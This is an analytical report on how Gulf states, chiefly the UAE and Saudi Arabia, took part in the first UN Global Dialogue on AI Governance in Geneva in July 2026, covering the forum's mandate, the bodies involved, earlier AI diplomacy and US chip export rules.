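# Gulf states at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026

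## The UN Dialogue and the Gulf bodies that took part

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a United Nations meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). It first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by calling for a global governance mechanism and wider access to AI, and a panel of 40 independent experts presented a report on AI's opportunities and risks. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) sent its AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, and Saudi Arabia sent a delegation under its communications minister. In the same week, the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, launched an ethics guidebook for policymakers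 at a session it ran with two Saudi bodies.

The Gulf states are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the six members of a regional bloc called the Gulf Cooperation Council. Any gains they could make in Geneva depended on what the UN had set the meeting up to do.

### The mandate

The Dialogue goes back to the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments promised two new bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a global dialogue. They agreed on how these should work eleven months later, in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

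The resolution gives the Dialogue seven subjects: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; gaps in countries' capacity; AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications; the compatibility of different governance approaches; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. It excludes military AI. The Dialogue takes place once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York.

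The Dialogue cannot make rules. In its *FAQ*, the United Nations describes it as "not a negotiating forum" and presents this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing. The only written outcome is a Co-Chairs' Summary, a non-binding account by the two ambassadors who led the meeting, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. A minister in Geneva could therefore set out a national position or announce an initiative without any other government having to accept, amend or vote on it. This makes the Dialogue a good place for Gulf states to gain visibility, but their announcements there carry no endorsement from anyone else.

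The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which are the closest the process comes to a decision. Those understandings then feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the universal membership that gives the process its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder.

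It is undecided whether the Dialogue will meet a third time. The General Assembly called it annual but set venues only for 2026 and 2027, and left the question of continuation to the same review. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that experts at a July meeting held after Geneva saw a mismatch between the scientific panel's three-year remit and the Dialogue's mandate, which they read as allowing only one more meeting.

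The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) supplies the evidence for these discussions. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommended them after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the Scientific Panel must give the Dialogue a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research. Tanner and colleagues note that its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

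Two findings in the Panel's preliminary report, launched on 1 July, matter for the Gulf. The first is that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries together. The second is that the divide between countries depends on their ability to influence how AI develops as well as on whether they can use it. Gulf governments that invest in data centres can read both findings as support for that investment, though the Panel did not draw that conclusion.

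### What governments asked for beforehand

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, coordinated the secretariat for the Geneva session. The UN began consulting on the Dialogue's agenda in January 2026 and received 1,532 written submissions. The results appear in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries get the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, and more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

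This is probably the most useful single fact about the audience that Gulf ministers faced, but ITU gave the order of priorities without any shares, so the gap between first and second place could be wide or trivial. The ranking also does not separate governments that need capacity from those that hope to supply it, and a wealthy Gulf state may well be in both groups. When the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) announced its delegation in *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), it addressed both safety and capacity, promising support for "inclusive, safe, and trustworthy AI governance" and for cooperation to bridge AI gaps.

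Delegations' statements in Geneva showed a related division over human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China. The Group of 77 is the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and all six Gulf states are members. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay, however, wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars concluded that universal access to AI, and the ability to govern it, was the recurring theme on which the Dialogue might deliver commitments. If they are right, the process favours states with AI resources to provide.

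### The two days

The programme listed in the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* opened with speeches by UN leaders and the Scientific Panel's presentation. Governments then had a two-hour plenary segment on the first day and a ninety-minute one on the second. Split among all the delegations present, this would have given each little more than a minute. Companies, academics and civil society groups joined governments in further plenaries, including a closing one called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which speakers summarised the main messages of the two days. A separate session earlier on the second day covered existing AI governance initiatives and their lessons.

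Between the plenaries came four thematic discussions of three hours each. The United Nations had folded the resolution's seven subjects into four clusters to make them manageable:

- AI opportunities and implications
- bridging AI divides, which took in capacity-building and open-source models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of governance approaches
- human rights, with transparency, accountability and human oversight

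A government and a non-governmental participant co-chaired each discussion. The DCO's secretary-general, Deemah AlYahya, had a place on a panel in the opportunities cluster, alongside Kenya's technology envoy, a deputy head of UNICEF and the founder of Alibaba Cloud. The panel was part of the official programme and separate from the DCO's guidebook session.

The UN counts 59 side events around the formal sessions. It also ran a Partnerships Hub, a voluntary showcase to which governments and others submitted more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives. At the meeting, Guterres announced a child safety pledge and a capacity-building network, and pressed for a global fund for AI.

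### How many people came

Published attendance figures disagree, and the highest count of participants is almost twice the lowest. Tammsaar gave journalists an early count on the opening day, recorded in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an automatic transcript that garbles the number of countries. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published a slightly higher count in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the lowest count, from a talk by both co-chairs immediately after the meeting. The Co-Chairs' Summary has its own count, which the civil society project CADE relayed in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

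| Who gives the figure | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Global Network Initiative, from the co-chairs | 2,200 | over 100 |
| United Nations, FAQ | over 3,000 | 163 |
| CADE, from the Co-Chairs' Summary | more than 3,000 | 163 |
| United Nations, opening-day briefing | more than 4,000 | about 170 |
| EEAS | over 4,200 | more than 170 |
| EJIL: Talk! | more than 4,200 | nearly 170 |

The figures may differ partly because the sources counted different things. Tammsaar spoke during the first day, so that number may reflect registrations more than attendance. The figure of 163 is for country delegations, whereas the totals around 170 seem to include every country with anyone present. Nobody has explained the 2,200. EJIL: Talk! cites the UN's FAQ for its figure of 4,200, but the FAQ now gives the lower number. The safest figures to use are over 3,000 participants and 163 delegations,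 because the UN settled on them after the event and they match the Co-Chairs' Summary.

Some of the confusion also arises because two other large meetings took place the same week. ITU's AI for Good Global Summit, a yearly showcase of AI applications, ran from 7 to 10 July in the same convention centre, Palexpo, with separate registration. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum, an older UN gathering on digital development, ran from 6 to 10 July. Together these two drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). These totals are not attendance figures for the Dialogue.

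Gulf announcements blur the distinction between the Dialogue and the events around it. The Saudi communications ministry placed the Dialogue "on the sidelines" of the AI for Good summit. The General Assembly had itself scheduled the meeting "in the margins" of the summit, but the ministry's wording understates the standing of a body with a mandate from the whole UN membership. The headline of the Digital Cooperation Organization's *DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session* (2026) overstates the connection by placing the organization's guidebook session "at" the Dialogue, while the text below places it on the sidelines. The Cyprus Mail dates the session to 8 July, a day after the Dialogue closed.

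### The Gulf bodies

The UAE has a single minister of state for AI. It created the post in 2017 for Al Olama, who still held it at the time of the Geneva meeting. The government later added the digital economy and remote work to the portfolio. The minister's office is responsible for the national AI strategy and represents the country on AI abroad.

Saudi Arabia divides work on AI governance among several institutions. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) is responsible for telecoms and digital policy, and its minister, Abdullah Alswaha, led the delegation. The delegation also included people from the Saudi Human Rights Commission. Another member, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, sits on the country's consultative assembly and had served on the UN advisory body that recommended such a dialogue in 2024.

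The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the government body for data and AI policy. Its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, travelled with Alswaha's delegation, and SDAIA was one of the DCO's two partners for the guidebook session.

The other partner was the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), a Riyadh centre under UNESCO's auspices that conducts research, promotes AI ethics, trains people and advises on policy. *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, describes the centre as a separate legal entity with financial and administrative independence. A national contact point supplied the entry, which lists SDAIA as the responsible organisation. ICAIRE may be legally independent, but its presence beside SDAIA on a platform does not provide a second, outside opinion.

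The DCO is an intergovernmental organisation of communications ministries that works on the digital economy. Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia launched it in 2020 on Saudi initiative. According to a statement carried by Zawya, it holds observer status at the UN General Assembly, and Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists organisations with that status among those entitled to attend the Dialogue. AlYahya could therefore take part on behalf of the DCO without being in a national delegation.

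"Saudi-founded and Saudi-hosted" is a fair description of the Digital Cooperation Organization, but "Saudi agency" would go too far. Its headquarters are in Riyadh, and MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Elected President Of Digital Cooperation Organization* (2021) records a Saudi presidency and the appointment of AlYahya, who is Saudi, as secretary-general. Saudi Arabia also chaired the executive committee in 2025. But the presidency rotates. Jordan held it in 2024, Kuwait in 2025 and Pakistan in 2026. The members also include two EU countries with no obvious reason to follow Saudi Arabia's lead.

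Ministers and representatives of all 16 member states of the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) met in Jordan in February 2025. The organization's *DCO Path for Digital Resilience and Social Prosperity* (2025) names them as Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cyprus, Djibouti, The Gambia, Ghana, Greece, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. The list includes five of the six Gulf states but not the UAE.

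The UAE was not about to join either. In February 2026, *China, Palestine among six countries seeking DCO membership* (Hossain, 2026) listed the applicants as Azerbaijan, China, Iraq, Lebanon, Palestine and Poland. On 28 August the Digital Cooperation Organization (2026) still had 16 members and announced eight candidates: Albania, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Lebanon, Palestine, Syria and Zambia. Each must complete its own accession procedures before becoming a member. AlYahya's organisation, which launched the guidebook in Geneva, therefore includes every Gulf state except the UAE, and the government Al Olama represented has no vote in it.

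## How Gulf states entered AI diplomacy, 2017 to June 2026

*Pakistan joins the Digital Cooperation Organisation (DCO) as a founding member*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the UAE and Egypt among the countries invited to found the organisation in November 2020. Neither became a founding member. By then the UAE had been building its own position in AI diplomacy for three years. It relied on a minister and on chairing or hosting meetings, while Saudi Arabia set up organisations and joined existing ones. In June 2026, Saudi Arabia spoke for the Arab states at the UN, and the UAE endorsed its statement.

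### A minister, an organisation and a declaration, 2017 to 2022

On 19 October 2017 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced a new cabinet with Al Olama, then 27, as minister of state for AI. The appointment came three days after the government announced its AI strategy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Minister for AI appointed in the UAE*. Sheikh Mohammed's stated aim was domestic. He wanted to make the UAE the "most prepared country" in the world for AI, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*.

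The post gave the UAE a minister who could speak about AI abroad and already had experience bringing governments together, though it carried no vote in any international body. Al Olama was managing director of the World Government Summit, an annual gathering in Dubai, and is now its vice chair, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. Other governments were slow to create similar posts. In Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026), a transcript of a panel in New Delhi, Al Olama said it was sad that not every country had an AI minister by 2026.

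The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) gave Saudi Arabia a standing forum of ministers. Its stated purpose at launch was to grow the digital economy and empower women, young people and entrepreneurs (Digital Cooperation Organization, 2020). The heads of ITU and the World Economic Forum attended the launch. Oman and Nigeria joined in April 2021, bringing the membership to seven countries with almost 480 million people, according to the Oman Observer's *DCO to support regional digital economy* (2021). Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, chaired the first ministerial meeting that month.

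The organisation's reference text on responsible AI, the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration (the Riyadh Declaration), dates from September 2022. It created no legal duties, but it was valuable to Saudi Arabia because an organisation with members in Africa and Asia now had a text on AI that carried Riyadh's name. Saudi Arabia held its Global AI Summit in the same month. There, SDAIA and a Saudi university announced a joint research centre, which the OECD's *Joint Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as part of an effort to make the kingdom a global leader in AI.

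### A UNESCO centre in Riyadh, 2023 to 2024

The DCO's membership was still limited to countries that chose to join a Saudi initiative. With ICAIRE, Saudi Arabia sought recognition from an organisation that nearly every country belongs to. The steps were:

- On 25 July 2023 the Saudi government decided to establish the centre, a date recorded in Saudipedia's *International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE)* (2024).
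- On 16 November 2023 UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all its member states, granted ICAIRE the status of a Category 2 centre, according to Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia shapes future AI ethics through UNESCO affiliated ICAIRE*.
- In September 2024 Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE signed a three-party agreement that put the status into effect, at the third Global AI Summit in Riyadh.
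- The Saudi cabinet later approved the centre's statute.

As a Category 2 centre, ICAIRE works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of UNESCO. It can use its connection with the UN system when it trains officials or advises governments, but it cannot speak for UNESCO or set standards for UNESCO's members. In 2023, the member states voted to approve this status for the one centre. *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research*, in the Saudi-owned Asharq Al-Awsat, describes the vote more broadly, as selecting Saudi Arabia to lead the global agenda on AI ethics.

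The signing ceremony also showed how close ICAIRE is to the Saudi government. Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center* names Alghamdi as both the signatory for Saudi Arabia and the chairman of ICAIRE's board. He is also president of SDAIA, the state's AI authority. Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute* calls the centre a "soft power play" aimed at international governance standards, which seems a fair description of its purpose.

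Saudi Arabia's connection with UNESCO helped it secure the next Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. By April 2026 UNESCO had agreed to hold the forum in Riyadh that September, with SDAIA as co-host and ICAIRE as a partner. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Showcases Saudi Arabia’s AI Governance Model at UN Session in Geneva* (2026) adds that SDAIA presented the Saudi approach to AI regulation to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in Geneva in April, more than two months before the Dialogue.

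### The UAE in Geneva and New York, 2025

The UAE first took a prominent role in UN discussions of AI governance on 10 July 2025, when Majed Al Mesmar, head of its telecommunications and digital government regulator, co-chaired the AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva with Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. ITU held the meeting with 53 other UN bodies during its AI for Good summit. It was separate from the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created less than seven weeks later.

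Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, condensed the discussion into ten points, the "Ten Pillars". They asked for:

1. practical frameworks, oversight and tools in place of further declarations of principle
2. policy that governments write together with companies, academics, technical experts, civil society and international organisations
3. transparency about how AI systems behave, use data and reach decisions
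4. inclusion that lets people help shape technologies and rules as well as use them
5. capacity-building for all countries, including money and stronger institutions
6. environmental and energy policy for AI infrastructure, with efficient data centres and renewable power
7. attention to particular fields such as health, education, farming and humanitarian aid
8. international technical standards, benchmarks and audit methods
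9. governance of large AI models and of compute, the computing power on which AI is trained and run
10. national policies that are compatible with one another and can change with the technology

The ninth point was the most directly relevant to Gulf interests. In it, the co-chairs listed access to compute alongside risk assessments and accountability for powerful systems, but did not say who would carry out the assessments or what would happen after a bad result. Human rights and national sovereignty do not appear in any of the ten points. Al Mesmar and Bouverot presented the text as their own vision, drawn from the day's discussions, so no government, including their own, had to accept it.

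Chairing let the UAE help word the summary and partner publicly with a European government. It also put an Emirati official's name to the second point, which gives companies and civil society a role in writing policy. A year later, however, the UAE endorsed a statement that put governments first.

In September 2025 the UN formally launched the Global Dialogue at a meeting in New York, and the UAE sent its minister of foreign trade, Thani Al Zeyoudi. Aletihad's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark AI Global Dialogue* (2025), a report from the state news agency, says that the UAE was invited to present its AI for Development work with Bhutan. Al Zeyoudi appeared with Bhutan's prime minister, Tshering Tobgay, and described uses of AI in public services, rural development, farming, health, finance and education. Al Zeyoudi argued that countries needed "advanced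 infrastructure" in a trusted environment, with guardrails against risk, before they could access AI safely.

The presentation suited a process in which many governments wanted help with capacity. A small Himalayan country was a persuasive partner for the UAE, a wealthy state that wanted to look like a supplier. The news agency's account gives no figures for the work's cost, its number of users or any improvement in services, so the presentation is better evidence of how the UAE wanted to be seen than of what it had delivered.

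### New Delhi, February 2026

Since 2023 governments have held a series of high-level AI summits outside the UN, first in the United Kingdom and then in South Korea, France and India. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, from 16 to 20 February 2026, the UAE secured the right to host the 2028 summit. Its role in the 2027 summit in Geneva is less certain because the Emirati and Swiss governments have described it differently.

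On 19 February the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Switzerland would host the 2027 AI summit. ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that Switzerland looked forward to working with the UAE, host of the following summit, "as partner for the Geneva summit". Two days later Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026) reported that the UAE would "co-chair" the Geneva summit, and Al Olama used the same description on stage, according to Al-Ain News' Turkish-language report *Yapay zekâ etki zirvesi*. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi meets President of Swiss Confederation* was more cautious, referring to Switzerland's "interest in partnering with the UAE" to host the event. By April Aletihad (2026) was calling the arrangement joint hosting.

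Swiss official documents contain no evidence of joint hosting with the UAE. The Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) names two Swiss ministries as the organisers. The Swiss cabinet had settled the financing a month before the New Delhi meeting, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). In August, the cabinet chose the theme, set two priorities and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work, according to the Swiss government's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which does not mention the UAE. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027, does not mention the UAE either.

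Both sides' statements indicate that Switzerland will host and organise the 2027 summit with the UAE as its partner, and that the UAE will host in 2028. Only the UAE uses the term "co-chair" so far, though Switzerland could still invite an Emirati minister to share the chair in Geneva. Switzerland's decisions in August are a good guide to what the UAE will gain in 2028, when it will choose the theme, the priorities and the person in charge.

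Any agreement in 2028 will probably be voluntary, as it was in New Delhi, where participants committed to promoting "voluntary, non-binding frameworks", according to Aletihad. That is close to Al Olama's preference. In the Digital Watch transcript and summary, the minister described a gradual approach in which the UAE adopts a technology such as ChatGPT at once and restricts it only if harm appears, while keeping its rules compatible with those of other jurisdictions. He also called the UAE "blessed to be part of the haves" and argued that having been poor before oil gave it a reason to invest in others, citing data centres and AI literacy programmes in Africa and Latin America. He presented the UAE as a convener that could bring neglected regions into AI discussions. On the same panel, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan spoke of sharing American chips and models with allies, a subject in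 which the UAE had a large commercial interest.

Saudi Arabia announced at the New Delhi summit that it had joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. The G7 countries launched the partnership in 2020, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, hosts it. The two merged their work on AI in 2024, and members now work together to apply the OECD's 2019 AI principles. The OECD says Saudi Arabia and Malta brought the membership to 46 countries. Saudi Arabia is the only Arab member named so far and gains a place on the partnership's ministerial council, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Joins Global Partnership on AI to Shape International Policy*.

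Of the steps Saudi Arabia took before Geneva, joining the global AI partnership put it in the setting it controlled least. It co-founded and hosted the DCO, and a Saudi official chairs ICAIRE, but in the partnership it is one of 46 members and works from principles that others wrote. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reports Alghamdi's case for Saudi influence there, including the claim that the kingdom ranks third in the world for contributions to the OECD's policy database, with more than 60 entries. National contact points can supply such entries themselves, so the ranking measures how diligently a government reports its policies and is little guide to their quality.

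The SDAIA president also said that membership would help extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East. SDAIA already had this aim in September 2024, when it signed a memorandum with the OECD on AI incidents on the grounds that the region had little data about them. In February 2026, Alghamdi still described the work as a future step. If it produces a usable record of AI failures in Arabic-speaking countries, it would be a more concrete contribution than most of the declarations of this period.

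### The General Assembly exchange of June 2026

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed Tuka AlHanai, an Emirati, to the UN's Scientific Panel. AlHanai is an assistant professor of computer engineering at New York University Abu Dhabi and one of the panel's two members from the Arab region, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The UAE government took credit for the appointment, but it cannot instruct AlHanai.

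On 19 June, 17 days before the Dialogue opened, the General Assembly met the Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa. Groups of countries could speak for five minutes each, and individual countries for three. The fullest record is the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript that relies on interpreters for statements in other languages.

Saudi Arabia's ambassador, Abdulaziz Alwasil, spoke for the Arab Group, the bloc of Arab states at the UN. Alwasil said that global AI governance should rest on consensus among member states and take account of their different levels of development and national priorities. The ambassador then made four requests:

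- that states keep the sovereign right to set their own AI policies
- that developing countries get fair access to AI technologies, infrastructure, computing resources and data
- that richer countries and institutions support capacity-building, research and the transfer of technology
- that ethical frameworks protect privacy and human rights while taking account of each state's culture and values

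Alwasil welcomed dialogue with companies, academics and civil society, provided that member states kept a "crucial" role, in the interpreter's translation, in any future arrangement. The Saudi state news agency's report, carried by Riyadh Daily as *Saudi Arabia, on Behalf of the Arab Group, Stresses Shared International Responsibility*, uses the word "central". Its last paragraph also mentions misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, which Alwasil does not raise in the UN transcript. The ambassador may have shortened a written text to fit the time limit, or the transcript may have gaps. The remarks in the transcript are mostly about sovereignty, access and development.

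The UAE aligned itself with this statement and with one that Uruguay had delivered for the Group of 77 and China. Uruguay's statement had a different emphasis, calling for comprehensive international frameworks that fully include developing countries, along with affordable finance and technology transfer. Uruguay also asked whether the Panel's report would contain concrete recommendations, and Bengio said it would not. India, another member of the Group of 77, had already urged the Panel to avoid prescribing policy, so the bloc was less united on this than its joint statement suggested.

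The UAE Mission to the UN then added its own priorities for Geneva: expanding AI for development, improving safety and responsible use, and the rights of women, children and people with disabilities. It asked whether the Panel's report would cover disability and the use of AI in humanitarian work. It also asked about AI's effect on energy, water and climate, including data centres powered by renewable energy, and linked this to the UN Water Conference that the UAE and Senegal were due to host in Abu Dhabi in December. The mission said it was proud of AlHanai's place on the Panel and promised full support for follow-up to the report.

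The UAE's questions were more specific than the Arab Group's requests, and the environmental one was awkward for a country building large data centres in a desert. But they were still questions for scientists, and nothing in the Emirati statement would have committed the UAE or anyone else to a rule.

### Sovereignty and what it leaves for a global body

There is a serious case for Saudi Arabia's request. Most countries use AI systems built by foreign companies. Ressa told the Assembly that independence had been contentious when governments negotiated the Panel, because developing countries know what it means to depend on systems they can neither inspect nor control. A global regulator could easily add to that dependence if the leading AI powers wrote its rules. Requiring consensus protects small states from this because other states cannot outvote them.

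Countries also differ in what they can afford to regulate. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, argued on Al Olama's panel in New Delhi that rules should fit each country's economic reality. The UN has no courts, inspectors or police of its own for AI, so a global rule will affect a hospital in Muscat or a bank in Manama only if the national government puts it into law and enforces it. A government that never agreed to the rule is unlikely to put much effort into doing so.

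The main objection is that if each state has a sovereign right to set policy and anything shared requires consensus, a global body can do little except exchange information and organise training. Consensus protects Bahrain and Kuwait, but it also protects the most powerful AI states, any one of which could block a safety rule that every other country wanted. Saudi Arabia's four requests are also uneven, because they treat access to chips, data and expertise as a matter for international cooperation but leave the conduct of governments and companies largely to each state.

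Other speakers in June described problems that national policy handles badly, although none was answering Saudi Arabia directly. Nepal's representative said that algorithms were reaching the country's farmers, students and small businesses without any international mechanism for assessing their standards. Nepal has the sovereign right to approve or ban such systems but may lack the means to test them. Deepfakes and cyberattacks, the risks in the Saudi news agency's account, cross borders, so a strict law in one country does little against an operator in another.

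Concern about fragmentation also came from outside Europe. Brazil, which supported the Group of 77 statement, warned against political and technical fragmentation, according to the United Nations transcript. It wanted the UN to build consensus on principles and on technical standards that work across borders. In New Delhi, Swiss President Parmelin had shared the Arab Group's fear that a few major powers would control AI governance, but he proposed a different remedy. He urged smaller nations to organise and spoke of building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

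The disagreement is sharpest over human rights. The Arab Group included them, which the Group of 77 would not do in Geneva a few weeks later. But it also asked that ethical frameworks consider the "national and societal values of each state", without saying what should happen when those values conflict with a right. A government could use the clause to justify building AI that works well in Arabic and respects local customs, or to defend surveillance that international human rights law would forbid. Poland's representative, by contrast, called dignity, fairness and privacy "not optional".

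Defenders of the sovereignty position can answer that compatible national rules are a realistic compromise, and the tenth of the Ten Pillars calls for them. States could agree on how to test a model or report an accident while each decides what to permit. This would give a global body useful technical work. But governments would still have to accept some common methods, and under the Arab Group's terms one government could block them by refusing.

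The objection has limited force against the July 2026 Dialogue, which had no power to make rules, whatever Saudi Arabia asked for. It applies more strongly to the talks on "common understandings" due before the 2027 New York meeting. If all 193 UN members must agree, those understandings are likely to cover capacity-building in some detail and restrictions on AI hardly at all. That would do the Gulf states little harm as builders of data centres and suppliers of AI programmes. But they would have more reason, as buyers of foreign companies' models, to want an outside body that could inspect those models.

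## Chips, data centres and alliances before Geneva, 2025 to mid-2026

Gulf governments can readily find land and build power stations for AI data centres, but chips are harder to get. The most advanced ones come mainly from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have them. On 10 July 2026, three days after the Dialogue closed, the US government made access much easier for the UAE but not for Saudi Arabia.

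### How access to chips works

Developers train and run large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of the most capable ones. Sellers must apply for a licence before shipping them to a restricted destination, and the bureau can refuse the licence or attach conditions. The controls also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between companies within the same foreign country, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi cannot freely resell its GPUs to a neighbour.

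The licence requirement for these chips is worldwide. However, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which contains the July rule, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces it only for certain groups of countries and certain companies. The companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement applies to these companies wherever they operate, so a Chinese company needs a licence for its data centre in Riyadh or Dubai just as it does at home.

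Saudi Arabia and the UAE learned how much they depended on US export decisions in late 2023, when the Biden administration widened its export controls and effectively stopped shipments of Nvidia's best chips to both countries. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, Washington feared that the chips would reach China because both countries had close ties with Chinese technology firms. Flagship Gulf projects stopped or fell behind. Chinese suppliers then offered AI platforms with few or no limits on use, but Gulf policymakers still preferred American technology. With no chip industry of their own, the two countries could either accept the Chinese offer or wait for Washington to change its policy.

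In May 2025, the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have set strict chip limits for the UAE and most other countries. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the Emirati company G42 then stood to receive far more computing power than the rule would have allowed.

### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed

The largest agreement dates from the same month. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, a company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, leads the project with American partners.

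In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A preliminary agreement would let it import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. But *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that exports stalled and Emirati leaders grew frustrated.

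The July 2026 rule replaced individual licences with a list of approved recipients. These can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Both the final recipient and every end user must be on the list. Other companies in the UAE still need licences, but they can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. MGX, an Emirati company that is not on the list, will have its licence applications reviewed "favorably".

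The terms for G42 and Core42 are unusual. Their approval expires automatically unless the bureau announces otherwise, and they must apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. The rule does not define that phrase. For a firm controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, it could mean anything from a new legal registration to a change of owner.

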